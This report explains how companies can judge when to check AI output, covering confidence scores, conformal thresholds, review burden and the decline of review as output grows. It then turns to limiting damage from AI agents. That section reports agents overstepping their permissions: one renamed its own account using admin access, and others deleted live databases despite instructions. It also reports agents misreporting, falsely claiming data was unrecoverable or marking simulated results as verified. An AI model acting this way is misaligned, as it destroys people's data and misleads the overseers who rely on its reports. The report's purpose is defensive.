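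A system's scores can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly between correct and wrong outputs, or the reverse. For example, 98% of the invoice assistant's drafts are correct, so if it scored every draft 98%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a clerk choose which drafts to check. If it instead scored every correct draft 60% and every wrong draft 50%, its scores would be badly calibrated, but a clerk could find every error by checking only the drafts that scored below 55%. Selective review depends mainly on discrimination. Calibration matters when someone uses a score as a probability, for instance to compare the expected loss from an error with the cost of a check.

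A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Language models often do badly on both counts. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six publicly downloadable models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% and their error rates from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. On seven of the datasets, scores based on the probabilities a model assigned to its own words had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.62. The AUC was about 0.8 on the eighth, which involved turning text into structured fields, the task most like reading invoices.

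On the other seven datasets, the best score came from asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how much the answers agreed. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.82. But measuring agreement can't detect errors that a model makes every time, like system A's errors on handwritten corrections.

### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of outputs that pass without human review. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones, lowers the error rate among the outputs that pass. The table shows this trade-off for the invoice company, using invented scores. The last column assumes that clerks catch 60% of the wrong drafts they check, as in the earlier example with planted errors.

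| Threshold | Drafts checked | Wrong drafts that pass unchecked | Error rate among passing drafts | Escaped errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all pass) | 0 | 200 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 80% | 500 | 100 | 1.05% | 140 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 104 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 86 |
| All checked | 10,000 | 0 | – | 80 |

Checking the 2,000 least confident drafts prevents 96 errors. Checking the other 8,000 as well prevents only 24 more, because few of those drafts are wrong. Selective review may also help the clerks stay attentive, since 8% of the drafts they check are wrong, compared with 2% of all drafts, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common.

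The example is somewhat optimistic because the invented scores have an AUC of about 0.87, higher than any Kotte measured. With an AUC near 0.5, the 2,000 least confident drafts would contain only about 40 of the 200 errors, about as many as a random sample of that size would.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The company has to estimate the true figures in such a table from a sample of drafts with verified answers. If it tries many thresholds on the sample, one of them may look good by luck. Conformal methods are statistical procedures that choose a threshold while allowing for chance, and they don't require the system's scores to be calibrated.

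Suppose the company wants at most 1% of the passing drafts to be wrong, and wants to be 95% confident of this. A procedure of the kind that Kotte describes has four steps:

1. Collect drafts with verified answers that nobody has used to build or adjust the system.
2. Fix a list of thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. Starting with the strictest, count the errors among the drafts that would pass, and calculate an upper bound on their true error rate, by the same reasoning as for the 3/*n* bound.
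4. If this upper bound is within the limit, go on to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that succeeded.

With 3,000 verified drafts in the same proportions as the table, 1,500 would pass at a threshold of 99%, and three of them would be wrong. The upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.5%, which is within the limit. At 95%, 2,400 drafts would pass with 12 errors, and the bound would be 0.8%, also within the limit. At 80%, 2,850 would pass with 30 errors, and the bound of 1.4% would be over the limit. The company would therefore use 95%.

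If the company repeated the whole procedure with many new samples, at most one in twenty of the thresholds it chose would let through more than 1% errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers the same type of guarantee for language models that grade other models' answers. When the grader is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. The guarantee covers only the cases the grader decides, not mistakes the person makes on the rest.

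The size of the safety margin depends heavily on the formula used for the upper bound. The simplest formula that Kotte tested adds √(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, where *n* is the number of passing drafts and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure. For 2,400 drafts and *δ* = 0.05, this margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the company could not certify a 1% limit even if every draft in the sample were correct. The example above uses an exact calculation for right-or-wrong results, which gives a margin of only 0.3 points.

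Some limits are out of reach without a lot of human review. Let *μ* be the system's error rate before any selection and *α* the limit. Even if the scores ranked every wrong output below every correct one, the share of outputs to hold back would be at least:

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

For the invoice assistant, with *μ* = 2% and *α* = 1%, the minimum share to hold back is about 1%. Holding back 101 wrong drafts would leave 99 wrong ones among the remaining 9,899. With the imperfect scores in the table, the company would have to hold back slightly more than 500 drafts, about five times the minimum. At a 10% limit, Kotte calculates a minimum of 15.6% for a large model that got 24% of a name-extraction task wrong, and 35.6% for a small model that got 42% wrong. A company can calculate this minimum before it spends anything on setting thresholds.

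### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the sample in a precise sense, called exchangeability. A second conformal method shows why this matters. It produces a set of possible answers, such as all the suppliers an unclear invoice might come from, instead of passing or holding back a single answer. A clerk has to decide only when the set contains more than one supplier.

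To set the threshold for 90% reliability, the company takes 999 invoices with known suppliers and scores how badly the model's prediction fitted the right supplier on each, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave that supplier. The threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new invoice, the set includes every supplier whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new invoice is exchangeable with the other 999, its score for the right supplier is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so the set has at least a 90% chance of including the right supplier.

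If something changes after calibration, such as the inputs, the new invoice no longer has an equal chance of each rank. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 tests. These tests were severe, since the models got 40% to 84% of the new cases wrong and the limit was 10%. Under a more gradual change, fixed thresholds failed in 15 of 25 tests, and thresholds that the software kept adjusting failed in one. But adjusting them requires knowing whether the outputs that passed were right, so somebody has to keep checking some of those outputs.

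The guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, varying only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model's output is weighted towards its most probable answers, and the numerical precision at which the computer stores the model. When these settings matched those used in calibration, the sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time, as intended. When they differed, this fell to 64% on average for the worst-affected dataset, and to 51% for the worst combination of settings. On another dataset, the average stayed within a few points of 90%.

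Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting which changes would do harm. Calibrating separately for every setting and using the most cautious threshold restored the 90% in nearly all cases, but it made the sets larger, which would give people more to check. Vendors may change such settings to save memory or computing time, so a company that buys access to a model should ask for notice of these changes as well as of new versions.

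The guarantee also applies only to the average over all cases. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on estimating uncertainty, warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to each kind of case. The error rate for German invoices could be far above the limit while the overall rate stays within it, as can also happen with the average in an ordinary test.

### Review burden in financial work

Review burden is the share of output that a person must inspect to keep the residual error rate within a set limit. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured it on six tasks modelled on the daily work of regulated financial firms:

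- copying twelve fields from a fund's offering document
- screening names against a reference list that contains near-matches
- checking whether a closing balance agrees with a log of transactions
- classifying clients under European financial rules
- summarising a public filing and citing its passages
- comparing fees and other terms across four filings

Ahuja gave each task to four models in three arrangements, for a total of 72 configurations, and ran each one three times. In the plain arrangement, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to quote a source passage and state its confidence for every item, and to decline to answer when the document did not support an answer. In the third, it did all this and then reread its work against the source and corrected it.

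Of the 72 configurations, 57 got every item right in one run on one case, which was enough to pass as a demonstration. Only 32 met Ahuja's much stricter production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and runs, identical output when the tool repeated a task, at least 95% of quoted passages to appear in the source, and an AUC of at least 0.70 for stated confidence.

By this standard, 25 configurations, or 44% of those that could have impressed an audience once, were not fit for regular use. Of these, 22 fell short on accuracy, 15 on confidence, eight on repeatability and six on quotations. Three failed on repeatability alone. One model got 92.7% of all items right but only 31.9% on the balance task. It did about as well as chance at judging whether a balance agreed and much worse at finding the size of the discrepancy, so a demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question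 could easily have gone well.

To estimate the review burden, Ahuja limited wrong items to 1%, chose a confidence threshold using half of the cases, and applied it to the other half.

| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| AUC of stated confidence | – | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Review burden | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Configurations within the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
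| Average time per run | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

The method gives the plain tool a review burden of 100% because, without confidence scores, a reviewer has no reason to skip one item rather than another. Asking for citations and confidence scores halved the burden and added about two seconds per run, though it did not make the tool more accurate. Self-verification lowered the burden by another five points but nearly doubled the time. It may also have made some answers worse. Accuracy differed between the plain and self-verifying tools in 15 comparisons, and the self-verifying tool was less accurate in 11 of them, though this could be chance.

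With both kinds of tool that state their confidence, the limit failed in 7 of 40 configurations. A larger margin for chance, such as the one conformal methods provide, should make such failures rarer, but people would have to check more output. The difference between 17 and 16 is only one configuration, which isn't enough to show that self-verification is riskier.

The averages probably hide large differences between tasks. All the tools copied fields without error, so checks had nothing to catch there. On summaries of real filings, the stated confidence had an AUC of 0.52, which made it almost useless for deciding what to check. A firm that mostly produces such summaries should not expect to skip checking half of them.

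Ahuja also warns that choosing the threshold with hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7, but this factor applies only to the plain tools. For the tools with citations and confidence, the figure with hindsight was 40%, not far below 49%.

Ahuja, the study's only author, set the production standard from personal judgment as a practitioner. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so real work would probably need more review. The burden figures also assume that reviewers correct every error in the items they inspect, but human reviewers miss many. During the study, Ahuja found a wrong answer key that had marked two models down for correct answers and given a third a perfect score because it made the same mistake. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but a company can cheaply repeat the comparison with its own documents.

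### When checking pays

Ahuja takes the 1% limit as given. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, instead works out how much checking is worth its cost. Let *q* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *k* the mean number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. An error that the clerk finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs *c* minutes later, perhaps in another department. If the clerk checks for *V* minutes, the chance of finding an existing error is:

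1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

With *k* = 5, a clerk finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. The clerk finds fewer errors in each minute than in the one before.

At the start of a check, the clerk finds errors at a rate of *q*/*k* per minute, and each one saves *c* − *R* minutes. A minute of checking therefore saves more than a minute only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* is greater than 1, or:

*q* > *k*/(*c* − *R*)

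Suppose checking a draft takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and a missed error loses 600. Catching an error then saves 590 minutes, so checking saves time overall if the assistant gets more than 5/590, or about 0.85%, of drafts wrong.

A clerk should keep checking until further searching costs more than it saves, which happens when the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to the same 0.85%. The best checking time per draft is *k* × ln(*q*/threshold). For the invoice assistant, with *q* = 2%, this is 5 × ln(2/0.85), or about 4.3 minutes, which adds up to 716 hours a month for 10,000 invoices.

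The clerks would find about 115 of the 200 wrong drafts and miss 85. Checking, repairs and the time later lost to missed errors would total about 1,580 hours. With no checking, the 200 errors would take up ten hours each, or 2,000 hours in total. Checking therefore saves about 420 hours a month, even though the clerks miss more than four in ten errors.

In this model, as long as the assistant's error rate is above the threshold, a better assistant saves clerks time but does not change the number of errors they let through. If 10% of drafts were wrong, clerks should spend 12.3 minutes checking each one, and they would still let 85 errors through. Once the error rate falls below the threshold, they should stop checking.

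Making errors easier to find does reduce escaped errors. If a display puts each value beside the matching words on the invoice and cuts *k* from five minutes to one, the threshold falls to 0.17%. Clerks would then spend about 2.5 minutes per draft, or 411 hours a month, and miss 17 errors instead of 85.

Good confidence scores help too. The four groups of drafts in the earlier table have error rates of 0.2%, 1%, 4% and 20%, from most to least confident. Under Lijo's formula, the clerks should skip the first group and spend 0.8, 7.8 and 15.8 minutes per draft on the others. That takes less time (367 hours) and lets fewer errors through (52) than spending 4.3 minutes on every draft.

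The simplified model assumes that a draft contains at most one error, that there are no false alarms, and that a clerk who finds an error always repairs it properly. But in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to correct a mistake they had noticed if correcting it took more work. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors, the formula for the best checking time no longer held exactly.

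The invoice company's most serious simplification is treating every missed error as equally costly, when a wrong account number can cost far more than a wrong date. The company can calculate a separate threshold for each kind of error. If a wrong account number does harm equivalent to 6,000 minutes of work, checking is worthwhile when the rate of such errors is above 0.08%. This method works only for harms that somebody can convert into time or money.

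### The difficulty of stopping

People often find it hard to tell when they have checked enough. Someone writing a report generally knows when it is finished, as Feigh points out, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where. Lijo's formula gives a time limit for a single draft, but the company also has to decide when it can stop checking the assistant's drafts altogether.

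It should stop if the error rate is below 0.85%, but it can only estimate that rate from drafts it has audited. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound implies that it needs 352 audited drafts without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

A good system will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.4%, less than half the threshold, the chance that all 352 drafts are correct is 0.996³⁵², or about 24%. About three times out of four, the company would keep checking when it should stop. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the system would fail about 30% of the time.

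A larger test that allows some errors is fairer. If the company audits about 2,000 drafts and accepts up to ten errors, a system at the 0.85% threshold still has only about a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true error rate of 0.4% passes about four times in five. The audits must be more thorough than ordinary checks, or they will miss errors and make the system look better than it is. In Lijo's model, finding 95% of errors takes 15 minutes per draft, so 2,000 audits would take 500 hours, which is less than one month of ordinary checking. The test result applies only to the same system and the same kind of invoice.

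### The cost of too much trust

A company that skips this work may take the error rate from a vendor's brochure instead. In Lijo's model, if people believe the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, but still check a little, they lose *k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per draft. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 10, they save about 12 minutes of checking per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall because of the errors they miss. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only about seven minutes per draft, so a company that is unsure should lean towards a higher estimate.

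Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers instead of people. The model Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that gave nine financial figures for three companies. It could look up the true figures one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

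Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs (30%). When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. Wrong figures got through in nine briefs (22.5%). By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused a later loss of 135 minutes.

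Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference, and seven errors still got through. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief, so all the damage came from skipped checks. Skipping them was sensible given a 3% error rate and the stated prices, so an accurate error rate would have helped where better reviewing skill would not.

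The experiment contradicted another part of the model, which predicted that checking would increase gradually with the stated error rate. In 96% of reviews, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. The experiment was a small test of one AI model, with planted errors and explicit prices. It provides no direct evidence about human reviewers, who seldom know either the error rate or the cost of a missed error.

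Lijo also had a smaller model draft 140 briefs without planted errors, and the model made no errors of its own. If these count as independent audits, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so this model's briefs did not need checking, but Lijo could know this only after auditing them.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

All these calculations assume that enough people are available to do the checking. AI can produce more output without producing more reviewers, so the share that people check may fall. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, puts the argument into a formula. Let *m* now be the share of checking that software can do however much output there is. When reviewers can't keep up, the share of output that gets a check is:

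*m* + (1 − *m*) × (reviewers' capacity/work waiting for them)

If software checks 20% of the output and reviewers have time to check half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checked share falls to 40%. If software can do all the checking, the share stays at 100% as output grows.

Hiring may not solve this for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito has not fitted this model to any real institution, and limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and scientific papers. The invoice company is different because an AI assistant does not make its suppliers send more invoices.

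Gan found that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept pace with submissions, at about four per paper since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were written entirely by AI, so human checking may not have kept pace with submissions.

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to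 only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. These changes are close to what Gan's formula predicts when output grows faster than capacity and software takes over part of the work.

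But the share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

However, reverts are a weak measure of errors. Somebody has to notice a fault and decide to undo the change instead of patching it, and code that is merely hard to maintain may never be undone. Even if the share of output that is wrong stays the same, doubling the output doubles the number of errors. By the researchers' estimates, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. The company was unusually keen on AI and had many new code repositories, which made it a favourable place for the experiment.

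The study therefore gives good evidence that people check a smaller share of output when it grows faster than they can review it, but it doesn't show how much this matters. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the earlier human reviews may have caught little, or the new errors may not have surfaced yet. Reverts can't distinguish between these explanations, but an audit of a random sample of changes from before and after the increase could.

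Other research on software suggests that the decline in review is widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. People reviewed those with traces of AI use less often than the others, typically by about eight percentage points. Reviewers' comments per line of code have also roughly halved since early 2024. When comparing work by the same developer in the same month, He and colleagues found no such gap between AI-written and other changes, so part of the eight-point gap may reflect who uses AI and for what.

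Automated review does not necessarily ease the load on the people involved. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The teams with the heaviest load may be the first to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer. The invoice company can do the same if its clerks must also check AI-written contracts and letters, leaving fewer hours for invoices. It can spend those hours on the drafts with the lowest confidence and those where an error would cost the most. It should also keep some time to check a random sample of the drafts that pass, or it won't notice if the confidence scores become unreliable.

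## Limiting damage when an AI agent acts wrongly

So far the invoice assistant has only drafted payments, so a clerk could read each draft before any money moved. If the company lets it act as an agent, the assistant could pay a supplier, change the bank details on file and email a confirmation within seconds. A clerk who reviews its work that evening can find errors, but too late to prevent them. The company therefore has to restrict in advance what the agent can do, and prepare ways to undo what it has done.

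Most known accidents involve no attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) collected 253 reports and rebuilt 96 of the incidents in software. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, an agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31% of the coding-agent failures it examined. Another 48 caused direct financial loss, for instance because an agent had set up expensive cloud servers.

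### Errors over many steps

An agent takes many steps to complete one task. If a task has twenty independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The agent would therefore make a mistake in nearly one task in five. It would make a mistake in more than half of tasks with 69 steps.

Independence is a poor assumption, though. Suppose each of the twenty steps is right 99% of the time. If no task contains more than one error, 20% of tasks contain an error. If all the errors fall in the same tasks, perhaps because a badly scanned invoice causes every step to fail, only 1% of tasks contain errors. So 99% accuracy per step means only that between 80% and 99% of tasks are entirely right.

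Agents' errors seem to cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain some of this, since they cause both the first failure and later ones. But when Sinha and colleagues, cited in the same paper, inserted wrong outputs into the record of a model's earlier steps, the model's later accuracy fell. A language model works from the text so far, so a false statement in that text becomes an input to everything that follows.

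The 82% figure also does not account for recovery. In the paper's simple model of a 100-step run, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of causing irreversible failure. Without recovery, only about 11% of runs avoid such a failure. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of removing an existing error, about 64% do. The figures are invented, but they show how much correcting errors quickly can reduce irreversible failures.

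### Where agents' errors begin

In the same paper, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University traced how errors spread through agents' work. Their worked example comes from a simulated software company that researchers use to test agents. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download the code and start a server.

The agent had administrator access to the company chat. It used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and the agent neither downloaded the code nor restored the account's name.

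Of the agent's 98 actions, only the name change and the misdirected message affected anything outside it. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have reversed either one. The agent could not have changed the name the way it did without administrator access.

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. The error that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the error was a wrong decision made despite adequate information, and in 26% it was a fabrication.

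In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), an agent had this evidence, but no agent acted on it. In 19 of those 60, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the places as verified.

Detecting a problem did not solve it either. Agents or tools flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent stuck in a loop made a new plan based on the same false assumption, and the loop returned in another form. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the error.

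Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and had to tie its entries to particular steps so that readers could check them. The researchers have no measure of agreement with human annotators, but for 88 runs they could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two steps were at most one apart in 59% of these runs. Claude's step was later in 11 runs, which the researchers checked by hand. An earlier step need not be a mistake, because a false assumption can precede the decisive step.

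The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The study also covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often an alarm for such contradictions would go off during successful runs. None of the 95 runs changed an outside system, so restoring the agent's state would probably help less often at a company whose agent sends messages and payments.

### Two deleted databases

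In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to Lemkin's own site, SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on changes, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent could still change the database. Lemkin had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

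The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he did. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a way to roll back database changes, but the agent had no access to it. In such an emergency, staff should ask the vendor or look up the recovery options themselves rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for testing and live use. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot modify the live database directly. It can still affect the live database indirectly, because if it deletes a column from the test database, publishing the app carries that change over. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

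A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's live data. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental firms lost access to bookings and customer records. The founder, Jer Crane, at first wrote that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the deletion he confirmed that the data was back.

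PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. According to Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Someone who deleted the data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used the interface for programs, which deleted the data immediately. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained the same difference to another customer, who had lost data on 13 April. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour period now applies to deletions through either the website or the interface for programs.

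Railway has an interest in emphasising the agent's part in the accident, but its admissions about the token and the missing undo are credible because they reflect badly on its own product. Both agents later produced apologies listing the rules they had broken, but these are weak evidence of why the agents acted, since a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything. The two cases do show that instructions can't be relied on to stop an agent. As Jarmak remarks, a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

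### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the company can restore the previous situation by itself before anyone has relied on the change. Reversibility therefore depends on the type of action, when it is corrected and how it was carried out. A wrong delivery date is easy to correct until the driver has left, and the PocketOS deletion would have been reversible if it had been made through Railway's website.

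Suppose the invoice company's agent emails one client's statement, with its negotiated prices, to another client. The company can delete its own copy of the email, ask the recipient to do the same, and apologise to the client whose prices it disclosed. But the recipient may refuse to delete the email, and can't be made to forget the prices. Wang and colleagues write that "a sent message stays sent". The action is irreversible even if the company can restore its own systems from a backup.

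A company cannot withdraw an email that gives the wrong meeting time, but a second email repairs nearly all the harm. PocketOS, by contrast, got its data back but still had an outage of more than 30 hours. A company should therefore consider how much harm an action would do as well as whether it can undo it.

Delaying an irreversible action leaves time to cancel it. If the mail software holds each message for 30 minutes, the company can cancel the misdirected statement during that time. This helps only if a person or program checks the message before it leaves. A program can apply a fixed rule that compares the client named in the attachment with the owner of the email address. Holding every message makes every client wait half an hour, so the company might hold only messages with attachments.

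| Agent's action | When the company can no longer undo it alone | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | When it next pays that supplier | Confirm the details by telephone before paying |
| Emailing a statement | When the message leaves the company | Hold the message and compare client with recipient |
| Making a payment | When the bank carries it out | Collect payments until evening, with a limit on the total |
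| Deleting records | When the grace period and the backups expire | Delay permanent deletion and keep a separate backup |

### Restricting the agent beforehand

**Narrow permissions** give the agent access only to what its task requires. The invoice agent, for instance, needs to read the supplier register but not edit it. Someone has to work out what each task requires, and the agent will sometimes stop because it lacks a permission. Staff may then grant it broad access to save time. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's own design made the broadest token the easiest to create. Narrow permissions also can't prevent mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take, such as paying the wrong registered supplier.

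**Separate test and live systems** would have protected Lemkin's data. They cost money to maintain, and a test copy never fully resembles the live system. The separation can also be incomplete. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) relays the account of a developer who asked an agent to work on a copy of his files. The copy included 614 folders that were really pointers to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. The story rests on a Reddit post that is no longer available, but the mechanism is plausible, and a company can prevent such deletions by denying the test agent write access to live files.

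With **held drafts**, the agent prepares an action that software carries out only after approval. This takes staff time and delays the work. The approval must apply to the exact action. If a clerk approves €1,250 and the agent then changes the amount or the account, the software should require a new approval. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection and still leave the action possible, so the company should test whether clicking "reject" stops the payment.

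**Spending and rate limits** cap the loss even when every other check fails. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to €200 each, with no limit on the total. If a fault made it issue a €200 refund every second for eight hours, it would pay out €5.76 million. With a daily limit of €2,000 and staff who review the refunds every day, the company would lose about €2,000. The drawback is that on a busy day, genuine customers have to wait until someone raises the limit. Limits on how many records an agent can delete or how many emails it can send work the same way.

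### When approval becomes a habit

People who are asked to approve hundreds of an agent's drafts soon click "approve" without reading them, which is consistent with what is known about reviewers' inattention. This is a reason not to require approval for everything. It is a weaker objection to holding a small number of drafts for approval, if approving them takes more than a click.

In the earlier testing example, 1% of the company's invoices showed new bank details. Asking for approval only in these cases produces about 100 requests a month, or five each working day. For each request, a clerk who can't see the account number on the invoice phones the supplier on the number already on file and types in the account number the supplier reads out. The software releases the payment only if the two account numbers match. At ten minutes per call, this takes about 17 hours a month, compared with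 the 716 hours calculated earlier for checking every draft.

The other 9,900 payments go to known accounts without individual approval, within the spending limits. Some of them will be wrong, but if the agent overpays a regular supplier, the company can usually deduct the difference from the next invoice.

This solution doesn't suit a delicate letter to an angry client, because nobody can check whether the letter is right by making a phone call or looking in a register. If sending a bad letter would also do serious and irreversible harm, the company should have a person write it, or at least give somebody enough time to read the draft properly.

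### Repairing the damage

Backups can restore deleted or altered records, as long as the agent can't delete the backups too. In the InternetUA case, the agent also destroyed the file history stored on the same computer. At PocketOS, the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, though Railway kept other copies elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work, which suggests the producers had no usable copy.

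A company should regularly restore a backup to a spare system and check that the records are complete. Otherwise, it may discover that a backup is faulty only when it needs it. These tests take storage and staff time. Restoring a backup after an error also removes correct work done since the backup was made. If the invoice company makes a backup every night and has to restore it at the end of the next day, it loses about 500 drafts, nearly all of them correct, so it may be better to recover only the damaged records.

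Restoring the company's records can cause a new error. If an agent pays a supplier €8,000 and the company then restores records from before the payment, the agent may pay again. The same can happen when the bank's confirmation gets lost, because the payment looks unfinished. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

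The usual remedy for duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever software repeats a request. If the bank receives the same key twice, it makes the payment once and returns the earlier result. An AI model writes the request afresh each time and may word it differently, which would change a key based on the wording. The payment software should therefore build the key from stable facts such as the supplier and invoice number. In LIMBO, another benchmark the paper cites, adding a key to every request cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

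Keys work only if the receiving service supports them, and a badly chosen key can block a legitimate second instalment. Without a key, the software should ask the bank whether the payment went through before retrying. If it can't find out, it should leave the payment marked as uncertain for a person to resolve. Jarmak describes a small demonstration in which one program crashed after sending a request, then sent it again and reported success, while a guarded version sent one request and stopped.

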